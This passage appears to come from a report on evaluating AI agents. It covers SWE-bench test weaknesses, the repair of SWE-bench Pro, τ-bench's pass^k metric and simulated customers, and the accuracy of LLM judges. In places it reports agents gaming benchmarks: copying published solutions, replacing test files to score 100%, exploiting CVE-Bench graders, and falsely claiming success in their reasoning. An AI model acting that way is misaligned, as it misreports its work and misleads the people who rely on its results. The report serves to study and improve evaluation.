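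People can also disagree about what counts as wrong. The main example in *SWE-ABS* is a change to how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The original fix converted the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out this step, so they would fail if a password were stored as a number. The issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords. A maintainer might still consider the omission a real bug, but an agent's developer could object that the conversion is another unstated requirement.

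### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest whether they would merge 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

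After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers graded the patches than when tests did. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so a rejected patch is not necessarily incorrect.

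The conditions were also harder than in normal work, because the agents got one attempt and could not respond to a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of these problems. The study shows that a test score and a merge rate are different measurements. But its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how often maintainers would accept patches from the agents of late 2026.

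The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a failed patch for only one of these issues. This result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's finding that over-strict tests were common. OpenAI looked only at tasks that had given a model trouble, and asked whether a test could reject a correct solution. METR used a small sample from three projects to check whether the tests had actually rejected an acceptable patch.

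### SWE-bench Pro and its repair

The data company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder and less contaminated. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and the fixes average 107 lines across four files. Each task adds written requirements to the issue to give the agent a better idea of what the tests check.

The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then audited them and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 faulty tasks, while a separate review by engineers found 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task where the instruction specified one space but the hidden test required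 two. It notes that OpenAI named no replacement. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

Dan and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale AI, released a repaired version in October 2026. They changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. They classified 403 of these 480 tasks as having faults that could make correct solutions fail, such as unstated requirements or an unreliable test setup. Another 56 had weak tests or gave away part of the solution, and the rest had other problems. Many repairs were small changes to how the tests run. When they rewrote flagged instructions, they accepted the repair only if an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution could write a solution that passed.

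The new version also restricts network access during a trial, so the agent can reach only the language model. When the internet was open, one leading model copied published solutions in 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those successes held up once the researchers blocked GitHub. The harness grades each patch in a fresh container, so changes outside the patch can't affect the result. An agent could still reproduce a solution that its model memorized during training.

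Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks. The benchmark is now *saturated*, meaning the best scores are so close to the maximum that the differences no longer show which agent is better. Dan and colleagues argue that it's still useful for cheaper models, the weakest of which scored 87.2%, and for comparing costs. They also selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%.

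Two things might have inflated the leading agents' scores. The fixes were public before the models came out, and the researchers found some of the faulty tasks by examining failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they were more likely to miss faults that affected only other models. Engineers checked every reported fault, which limits the second effect, but a score of 99.4% on repaired public tasks doesn't mean that an agent would resolve 99% of the issues in a new project.

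### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help developers find such faults earlier. They studied 17 benchmarks that major AI companies use or that have won academic awards, along with earlier reports of errors and established practice in software testing. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Developers can use it to check, for example, whether an agent could access the answers, whether the environment is clean before each trial and whether they have reported statistical uncertainty.

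For code, it recommends that people check the tests and that developers measure the tests' quality objectively, for instance by *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run. People did check the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but coverage alone would not have solved its problem. In *SWE-ABS*, the first set of generated tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks, and adding tests for better coverage raised this only to 198. The tests aimed at plausible wrong patches raised it to 251.

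The researchers applied the checklist to SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, giving each benchmark one point for every item it satisfied. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in reporting, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design.

Every item counts equally, so the points don't show how much a fault matters, and the researchers measured this in separate experiments. Faulty grading raised WebArena scores by at most 5.2 percentage points, but in SWE-Lancer, which also grades code with tests, an agent could replace the test files and score 100% without solving anything. The examples of the empty-reply agent on τ-bench and the OSWorld graders that stopped working when websites changed come from the same assessment.

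The researchers also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. One type of attack makes a database pause. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command but did not check that the command had run, which raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. In another type of attack, agents were supposed to make the application contact a server, but they could reach the server directly. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. The researchers reported that their changes reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points overall, and security experts confirmed the result.

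### The case for grading by tests

Despite these faults, tests have the usual advantages of grading with code, such as consistency and low cost. Epoch AI can run all of SWE-bench Verified in 62 minutes on one 32-core machine.

Tests are also easy to repair. Because the leaderboard keeps the submitted patches, *SWE-ABS* could regrade 11,041 of them without running any agents. The cost was about $5 for each task whose tests it strengthened. Repairing SWE-bench Pro took more work, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on the reported faults, but everyone who uses the benchmark can benefit.

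Tests are objective in that they apply the same standard to every patch, but the programmers who wrote them had one particular fix in mind. Tests also can't easily show whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions, which mattered to METR's maintainers. Anthropic suggests adding an LLM judge to assess code quality, while still using tests to check whether the code works.

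## How τ-bench uses simulated customers and repeated trials

A coding agent usually gets its whole task in writing at the start, but a customer-service agent has to find out what the customer wants. The customer may leave out details or change the request after hearing the price. τ-bench tests how agents handle this by having a second language model play the customer. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. When the conversation ends, the grader checks whether the database matches the expected final state. τ-bench also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k trials of the same task, because a company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time.

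### An airline booking

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the instructions for one of the airline tasks. The customer, Sophia Silva, wants to fly one way from Chicago to Philadelphia on 26 May, on the same flight she booked for 10 May. She doesn't know the flight number. She wants to bring a second passenger, sit together in economy, spend at most $500 and pay with a single travel certificate. She will travel alone if, and only if, the price is above $500.

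Only the model that plays Sophia receives these instructions. It also follows general guidelines to reveal details gradually, invent nothing and end the conversation once the customer's goal is met. The agent receives the airline's policy and twelve tools, six of which can change the database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

Sophia's first message might mention only the date and the two cities. The agent asks for her user ID, finds the 10 May flight among her reservations and looks up the same flight on 26 May. Suppose two seats cost $560. The agent tells her the price, she drops the second passenger, and the agent books one seat and charges it to a certificate. The grader then looks for a reservation with that flight, passenger and payment. If the agent booked two seats or charged a credit card, the trial fails, even if the conversation was pleasant. For some tasks,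 the grader also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts.

The agent can ask its questions in any order because the simulated customer answers whatever it asks. This avoids the main weakness of recorded tests like Mind2Web. But no two conversations are quite the same, so a trial can fail because of something the customer said.

### Phone repairs, a bank and voice calls

In the original tasks, only the agent can change anything. τ²-bench, which Sierra announced in June 2025, adds a telecom company whose customers have tools too. In one task, a phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card has come loose. The agent can't fix either problem itself, so it has to guide the customer through the repair. The grader then checks whether the phone is connected.

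Barres and colleagues generated the telecom tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with code that causes it, the actions that repair it and a check of the result. Software confirms that the checks pass after all the repairs and that the task stays unsolved until then. This method produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

The researchers also ran these tasks without a customer, giving the agent all the tools and a written description of the problem. GPT-4.1's success rate was about 18 percentage points higher in this setting, and the rate for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, was about 25 points higher. Much of the difficulty therefore came from working with the customer, but both models did worse on longer repairs even when they worked alone.

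Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes a third version, released in March 2026, that adds banking tasks and voice calls. The banking agent has to search 698 documents for the right procedures, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that a task requires information from 18.6 documents on average. In the voice tasks, the simulated customer may interrupt, speak with an accent or call from a noisy café over a bad line. If the agent mishears a letter in a name, it may be unable to confirm the customer's identity, and then it can't do anything else.

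The scores below are average success rates, or pass^1. The first comes from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a list of published results. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* reports the company's own tests of the models it offers. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists the results the German company Aleph Alpha published for its Kolibri-1 model.

| Domain | Model | Success rate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
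| Telecom | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | by May 2026 | LLM Stats |
| Telecom | Kolibri-1 | 94.7% | October 2026 | LLM Reference |
| Airline | Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | 22 October 2026 | OpenRouter |
| Airline | Kolibri-1 | 76.7% | October 2026 | LLM Reference |
| Retail | Kolibri-1 | 69.9% | October 2026 | LLM Reference |
| Banking | Kolibri-1 | 38.1% | October 2026 | LLM Reference |
| Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | May 2026 | Sierra |
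| Voice calls, realistic conditions | best of three voice agents | 38% | March 2026 | Sierra |

Telecom was the hardest domain in 2025, when GPT-4.1 completed 34% of its tasks, but it is now nearly saturated. Banking is still hard even when the agent doesn't have to search. When Sierra gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best success rate at launch rose only from about 25% to 40%.

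The table mixes test setups, so small differences between scores mean little. OpenRouter runs the airline test to compare the providers that host a model, and says that a score reflects both the model and its provider. gentic.news reports 98.0% on telecom for GPT-5.5 with the note "no prompt tuning". A developer who adapts the agent's instructions to the benchmark may get a higher score from the same model.

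### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The number of ways to choose k of the n trials is written C(n, k). The two measures for that task are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials in which at least one trial succeeded, calculated by subtracting from 1 the share in which every trial failed. The second gives the share in which every trial succeeded. Evaluators calculate both figures for each task and then average each over all tasks.

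If an agent succeeds in three of four trials, three of the six possible pairs of trials contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

Squaring the observed success rate, which would give 0.75², or about 56%, overestimates reliability on average. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time, so its true chance of succeeding twice in a row is 25%. In two trials, it has a 25% chance of two successes, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of none. Squaring the observed rate gives 100%, 25% and 0% in these cases, which average 37.5% when weighted by their probabilities. The formula gives 100%, 0% and 0%, which average to the correct 25%.

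The formulas need at least k trials per task, and with exactly k trials the pass^k estimate is rough because each task counts as either 0 or 1. A report should also state k, because pass^8 is normally lower than pass^4 for the same agent. In the original 2024 tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

### Why a mean success rate does not determine reliability

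The three agents below all have a mean success rate of 75%.

| Success rate on each task | Mean | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 50% on the other half | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| 100% on three quarters of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

For the first agent, pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. The second agent scores 100% on half the tasks and 0.5³, or 12.5%, on the other half, for an average of about 56%. The third agent gets the same result on a task every time, so its pass^3 equals its single-trial success rate.

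With a mean of 75%, pass^3 can be anywhere between 42% and 75%, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. The range is much narrower when the mean is near 100%. An agent with a mean of 99% must have a pass^4 of at least 96%, so repeated trials can add little on the telecom tasks.

On banking tasks, GPT-5.5 has a mean success rate of 37.4%. If it had the same chance of success on every task, as in the first row of the table, its pass^4 would be about 2%, but Sierra reports 20.6%. The model must succeed fairly reliably on some tasks and fail most of the time on others.

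pass^k is the chance of serving k customers in a row without a failure only if they all have the same request. If three customers of the kitchen shop have requests chosen at random from the test set, each of the three agents above has the same 42% chance of serving all of them correctly. But the third agent's failures are easier to manage because it always fails on the same requests, so the shop can find these in testing and send them to human staff. The first agent may fail on any request, including a refund that it handled correctly the day before.

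The choice of measure depends on how the results are used. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that deal with customers. A programmer can ask for five patches and keep the one that works, provided there is a good way to identify it. A customer service agent's actions, such as issuing refunds, take effect immediately and can be hard to reverse, so a company can't let the agent make five attempts and then keep only the best one.

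### Faulty answer keys and their repair

An agent that does nothing passes every task in which the right response is to refuse. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that gave only empty replies, and it scored 38% on the airline tasks this way, slightly ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o.

Repeated trials make this problem worse. The empty agent leaves the database unchanged every time, so its pass^k stays at 38% for any k, while GPT-4o's falls as k rises. The empty agent's lead would therefore grow with k, even though pass^k is meant to show whether a company can depend on an agent.

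τ²-bench can also mark a good solution as a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a booking task with a solution that was better for the customer. The agent can take any path to the expected database, but if a task has two good final states and lists only one, reaching the other counts as a failure. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends that the answer key include every state that a successful agent could reach.

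Reviewers also found errors in the answer key or instructions for 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* lists the kinds of error, including wrong passenger details, cancellations that the policy forbids and requests for dates in the past. An agent that followed the policy could fail such a task every time.

There have been several repairs:

- τ²-bench divides the grading criteria into types. Besides the database, a task can require certain actions or statements from the agent, which would catch an agent that says nothing. In telecom, every task starts with a fault, so doing nothing doesn't repair the phone.
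- Researchers at Princeton dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks and use the other 26. With so few tasks, each is worth almost four percentage points.
- For τ³-Bench, Sierra corrected tasks in all three older domains. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon called τ²-Bench Verified, and others from users, including Anthropic. systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench* notes that the maintainers have since marked the original version as outdated.

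A score on "the τ-bench airline tasks" may therefore be based on the original 50 tasks, the subset of 26 or a corrected set. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.

### When the simulated customer makes a mistake

The model that plays the customer can stop following its instructions or add a detail that isn't in them. If Sophia asked for a different flight as a result, the agent might book it and fail the task.

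Barres and colleagues measured how often this happens by having two annotators review each of 200 conversations between an agent and a simulated customer, both based on GPT-4.1. The annotators checked whether each customer message followed the customer's instructions and guidelines and continued the conversation naturally. They also checked the customer's use of tools. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete, and benign otherwise.

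| Domain | Conversations | With a critical error | With a benign error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% | 47% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% | 16% |

The researchers attribute the lower rate in telecom to the customer's tools. A simulated customer that can look up the state of its phone has less need to improvise. The difference in total errors is too large to be chance, but the 6% for critical errors represents only three conversations, so that difference is less certain.

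Critical errors by the simulated customer limit what any agent can score. If 13% of airline conversations contain one, even a perfect agent would average no more than 87%, and its pass^4 would be about 57% if the errors were spread evenly over the tasks. Some of an agent's apparent unreliability may therefore come from the simulated customer. However, these error rates are for one model from 2025 and can't all still apply, since no agent could average 99% on telecom if 6% of the conversations contained critical errors.

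The annotations also leave out errors that help the agent. If the simulated Sophia agreed to pay by credit card after all, or gave away a detail that the agent was supposed to look up, the task would become easier. Such an error would count as benign because it doesn't prevent completion, even though it could turn a failure into a success. The study didn't compare simulated customers with real ones, but it did test two personalities in the telecom tasks, a patient office administrator and an anxious retired librarian who struggles with technical terms. Agents generally did better with the administrator.

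*τ-Voice*, the later study behind the voice tasks, traced 79% to 90% of failures to the agent's behaviour. These percentages can't be compared with the error rates above because they are shares of failed trials, not of all conversations.

Reading conversations by hand is too slow for every test run. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple for agents that work with images, therefore uses an LLM judge to check whether the simulated user behaved coherently. A second judge assesses the agent, and code checks the final state. An evaluator could use the first judge to find conversations that the simulated customer spoiled and run them again. The evaluator would have to rerun spoiled successes as well as spoiled failures, since repeating only the failures would raise the score.

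### Whether newer agents are more reliable

Average scores on τ-bench have risen a great deal since 2024. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked whether reliability has kept up. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 sound airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Where possible, they set the models' *temperature* to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from the models' choice of words, but results still varied from trial to trial.

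pass^k rises whenever an agent gets better on average, so the researchers wanted a measure of consistency alone. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, their *outcome consistency* is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks. It is 1 for a task with the same result every time and 0 for a task that succeeds half the time. The three agents with a mean of 75% would score 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the figure is useful only alongside a success rate.

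Outcome consistency was modest for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. They coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed.

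On Princeton HAL's page of airline results, one agent has an accuracy of 78.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.50, while another is less accurate (59.2%) but more consistent (0.65). Every consistency score on the page corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 26, so the scores seem to be the share of tasks with the same result in all five trials, which is a stricter measure than the formula in the paper. If so, the accuracies imply that the first agent completed between 10 and 13 tasks in all five trials, and the second between 9 and 13. The two may therefore have the same pass^5, even though the first is 19 points more accurate.

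The main finding of Rabanser and colleagues is that overall reliability improved only a little in 24 months, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and *predictability*, which is high when the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Some of the slow progress may come from how they built this score, since most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures and had little room to improve on them. The score also depends on accuracy more than the researchers intended. For example, an agent that always says it is 100% confident gets a predictability score equal to its success rate.

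Sierra's banking results look more encouraging. Between March and May 2026, the best mean success rate rose from 25.5% to 37.4%, while pass^4 more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%. The two findings are compatible, because solving more tasks raises pass^4 but doesn't by itself raise outcome consistency. Pass^k is more useful for judging whether a new model will serve a company's customers better, and outcome consistency is more useful for finding out why the model still fails.

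Reliability matters more when nobody reviews an agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their uneven results, because a person reviews the code. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful under that kind of review. If the kitchen shop lets the same agent issue refunds on its own, nobody will catch its failures before they take effect.

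## How accurate language models are as graders of agents

τ-bench can grade most trials with code because it controls the database. An evaluator has no such access to the database behind a live shop or airline website. If an LLM judge grades the trials instead, the reported success rate depends on the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's.

In *The Eval Engineering Lifecycle and How to Implement It*, a guide from the software company Splunk, Bhavsar puts a generic LLM judge's accuracy, meaning its agreement with human judgment, at 60–70%. The guide says subject experts can raise this to 90–95% by reviewing the failures the judge missed and spelling out what a good answer requires. It cites no study for either range and doesn't say which judge, tasks or people the figures are based on. This makes them hard to interpret, because the same judge's accuracy can vary considerably between sets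 of trials.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and kappa

Suppose experts at the kitchen shop grade 1,000 trials and find that 100 succeeded. An LLM judge grades the same trials and correctly labels 90% of the successes and 80% of the failures.

| | Judge says success | Judge says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say success | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Experts say failure | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

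Four measures describe how well the judge did:

- *Accuracy*, or agreement, is the share of all verdicts that match the experts': (90 + 720) / 1,000 = 81%.
- *Precision* is the share of the judge's successes that are real: 90 / 270 = 33%.
- *Recall* is the share of real successes that the judge finds: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- *Cohen's kappa* (κ) measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It equals (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if both graders gave out their verdicts at random in the same proportions. Here e is 0.27 × 0.10 + 0.73 × 0.90 = 68.4%, so κ is about 0.40. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

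The judge reports a success rate of 27% when the true rate is 10%, and two thirds of the successes it reports are failures. It mislabels only a fifth of the failures, but failures outnumber successes nine to one. A judge that always answered "failure" would be 90% accurate on these trials, which is enough to reach Bhavsar's upper range, but its recall and κ would both be zero.

If 60% of the trials had succeeded, the first judge would have marked 62% as successful, with a precision of 87%. Its ability to recognise successes and failures is the same in both cases, and only the *base rate*, the share of trials that really succeed, differs. Precision measured on an easy benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on a hard one.

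An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the reported success rate. Let s be the true success rate, r the judge's recall and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The reported rate q is then s × r + (1 − s) × f, which gives

s = (q − f) / (r − f) = (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 10%.

The correction recovers the overall rate but doesn't identify which 90 of the 270 reported successes are real. It is also sensitive to errors in f. Estimating f at 0.18 instead of 0.20 would give a corrected rate of 12.5%, and estimating it at 0.22 would give about 7%.

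### What AgentRewardBench found

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) is the most detailed test of LLM judges for web agents. It collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks came from five benchmarks: WebArena; VisualWebArena, which adds tasks that involve images; AssistantBench, which uses real websites; and WorkArena and WorkArena++, which cover office work on the business platform ServiceNow.

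Six experts who research web agents labelled the trajectories. They used the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning to judge whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had risked unintended side effects and whether it had repeated actions in a loop. A second expert labelled the GPT-4o agent's trajectories on WebArena and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of cases.

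The researchers tested 12 judges on 1,106 of the trajectories. Most judges read the agent's actions and reasoning, plus the final page as either a screenshot or an *accessibility tree*, a text outline of the page's elements. The table compares three of them with the benchmarks' usual grading rules. The accuracy figures follow from the published precision and recall and the agents' success rates as judged by experts, which correspond to 295 successes.

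| Grader | Precision | Recall | Accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 84% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 75% |
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 85% |
| Always "failure" | none | 0% | 73% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the successes each one reported were wrong. Lù and colleagues conclude that LLM judges were not yet a reliable way to measure what agents can do. A judge with 70% precision can still be 86% accurate, because most trials failed and the judge recognised most of the failures. Eleven of the twelve judges had precision between 61% and 70%, and agreement between 82% and 86%. Bhavsar's lower range is for agreement, so it should be compared with the second range, although it is closer to the first.

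The rules were about as accurate as the best judge but erred in the opposite direction, marking 44% of the real successes as failures, often for trivial reasons. For example, one WebArena task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. This is a failure of outcome validity, like the rounding error in CORE-Bench.

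Such errors would matter less if they affected every agent equally. The next table shows each agent's success rate on WebArena according to each grader. The "corrected" column applies the formula above to the judge's verdicts, using the judge's average error rates across the four agents.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | GPT-4o judge, corrected | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 62% | 30.8% |
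| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 40% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 44% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o's success rate 9 percentage points above Qwen2.5-VL's, but the judge and the rules both put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. The correction doesn't restore the experts' order, and it makes the estimate for Llama 3.3 much worse. The correction assumes the judge errs equally often on every agent, but this judge overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and Llama 3.3's by only 5. Evaluators therefore need the judge's error rates for each agent they compare.

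### Why the judges passed failed trials

Lù and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and found that it often accepted the agent's false claims. In one trial, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation.

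Other mistakes came from missed details. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge described the cereal as purchased. Another agent found a travel time but reported the task as impossible, and the judge still passed it.

Giving a judge more information didn't always improve its precision. A judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot, 61.5% with the accessibility tree and 62.1% with both, though these differences are small.

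The judges did far worse at spotting side effects, such as buying products the user had not asked for. The experts found these in 72 of the 1,106 trajectories. The GPT-4o judge caught 66 of them, a recall of 92%, but it flagged more than three quarters of all trajectories. Its precision was 7.7%, hardly better than the 6.5% expected from flagging trajectories at random. At that precision, a shop that used the judge to look for unauthorised refunds would have to read 13 warnings, on average, to find one real case.

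### WebJudge and Agent-as-a-Judge

WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, grades an agent in three steps. A language model first lists the key points of the task. For the legal jobs in San Diego County, these would be the type of work, full-time hours, the location and a salary of at least $4,000 a month. The model then selects the screenshots relevant to these points. Finally, it reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. This reduces the risk that the judge overlooks a requirement or misses the decisive screenshot among dozens of others.

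WebJudge, using OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with people on about 85% of trials. On AgentRewardBench, its precision was about 82%, against just under 70% for the best of the original twelve judges. The trajectories and expert labels were the same, so the gain must come from a better judge, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new method.

A grader that agrees with humans 85% of the time can still be far off on one agent's success rate. WebJudge gave Yutori's Navigator a success rate 14 points lower than human graders did. If both graded the same trials, they must have disagreed on at least 14% of them. If they agreed on 85%, nearly every disagreement was a trial that humans counted as a success and WebJudge counted as a failure.

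An earlier study, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) by Zhuge and colleagues, reported results closer to Bhavsar's. It gave the judge tools to open and search the files that a coding agent had produced, and tested it on 55 programming tasks with 365 requirements in total. When grading an agent called OpenHands, this judge agreed with the human verdicts on about 90% of the requirements, while a plain LLM judge agreed on 60% to 71%, depending on how much information it received.

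These figures resemble Bhavsar's two ranges, but the improvement came from letting the judge inspect the work, without an expert refining its criteria. The plain judge also reached about 84% agreement with people on a weaker agent, MetaGPT. The base-rate problem applies here too, because MetaGPT met so few requirements that a judge could agree most of the time by always answering "no".

### Validations from 2026

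Benchmarks now often test their own judges, and some of the results are much better. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents that have to work out a user's preferences or ask about them. In *TALK, EVALUATE, DIAGNOSE* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026), a judge decides which subgoals an agent reached on tasks from τ²-bench and the phone-assistant benchmark ToolSandbox. The table compares the judges in these two papers with those in PERSONATRAIL (Yang and colleagues) and MM-ToolSandBox (Ma and colleagues).

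| Study | Judge | Human labels | What the judge saw | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 trajectories, one annotator each | Actions, screenshots, list of criteria, the user's profile and hidden answers | 97.0%, κ = 0.94 |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 cases for each of three measures, labelled by three of the researchers | Final page and, depending on the measure, the user's preferences and the agent's reasoning, or the correct page | 95%, 88% and 97% |
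| Chong and colleagues | GPT-4.1, majority of several runs | 274 subgoals from trials of four agents | Conversation and tool calls, with one subgoal at a time | κ from 0.60 to 0.94 |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 trajectories, three experts each | Conversation, tool calls and results | 86%, κ = 0.71 |

Some of these judges had an easier question. In one iPrefBench task, the user asks the agent to pay back a friend who bought the concert tickets. The judge is given the friend's name, Theo Nguyen, and the amount, $85, so it only has to check whether the agent sent that payment. PERSONATRAIL's 97% is for a similar question, whether the agent returned to a page whose address the judge has. Agreement was lowest, at 88%, where the judge had to decide, partly from the agent's reasoning, whether the agent had applied the user's preferences.

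Even an older model can agree closely with annotators when the questions are narrow. Chong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the grader, and its κ for the GPT-5 agent was 0.84 on airline tasks and 0.92 on ToolSandbox. A typical subgoal is that the agent should turn on wifi, which is easier to check than whether a web agent has met every part of a request. However, annotators could mark a case as ambiguous, and the researchers counted every such case as agreement, which raises the scores.

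With the GPT-4.1 agent, the same judge reached only 0.71 and 0.60. It may have been too lenient with an agent based on the same model as itself, but κ also tends to fall when nearly all cases have the same answer. If two graders agree on 92% of cases, κ is 0.84 when half the cases are successes and about 0.56 when 90% are. The 77 subgoals for this agent are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

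The agreement rate also depends on which cases are checked. For each measure, Yang and colleagues picked 50 cases that the judge had passed and 50 that it had failed. This gives enough of both to examine, but in real use the judge may pass far fewer than half, so the agreement rate in the sample may not hold for the whole benchmark. The 88% agreement also doesn't determine the judge's precision, which could be anywhere from 76%, if all 12 disagreements were among the passes, to 100%, if all were among the failures.

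Ning and colleagues don't explain how they sampled their trajectories. Only one person labelled each trajectory, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would have disagreed. They regraded all trajectories with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on 96.4% of task results, but two judges can make the same mistakes.

MM-ToolSandBox has the lowest reported agreement rate, but its judge may be the best of the four at avoiding false successes. The judge passes a trial only if the agent meets five criteria, including accurate information and no side effects. Experts passed 44 of the 100 trajectories. The judge passed 34, including 32 that the experts had passed, so its precision was 94% and its recall 73%. Ma and colleagues chose this judge partly because it was strict, and they treat their reported success rates as a lower bound.

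The GPT-4o judge on AgentRewardBench also agreed with experts on 86% of trajectories. But it passed 351 trajectories while the experts passed 295, so it overstated the success rate, whereas the MM-ToolSandBox judge understated it. The difference in base rates explains only part of the gap in precision. At AgentRewardBench's success rate of 27%, the MM-ToolSandBox judge's error rates would still give a precision of about 88%, although this estimate is uncertain because it relies on only two false successes among 56 failures.

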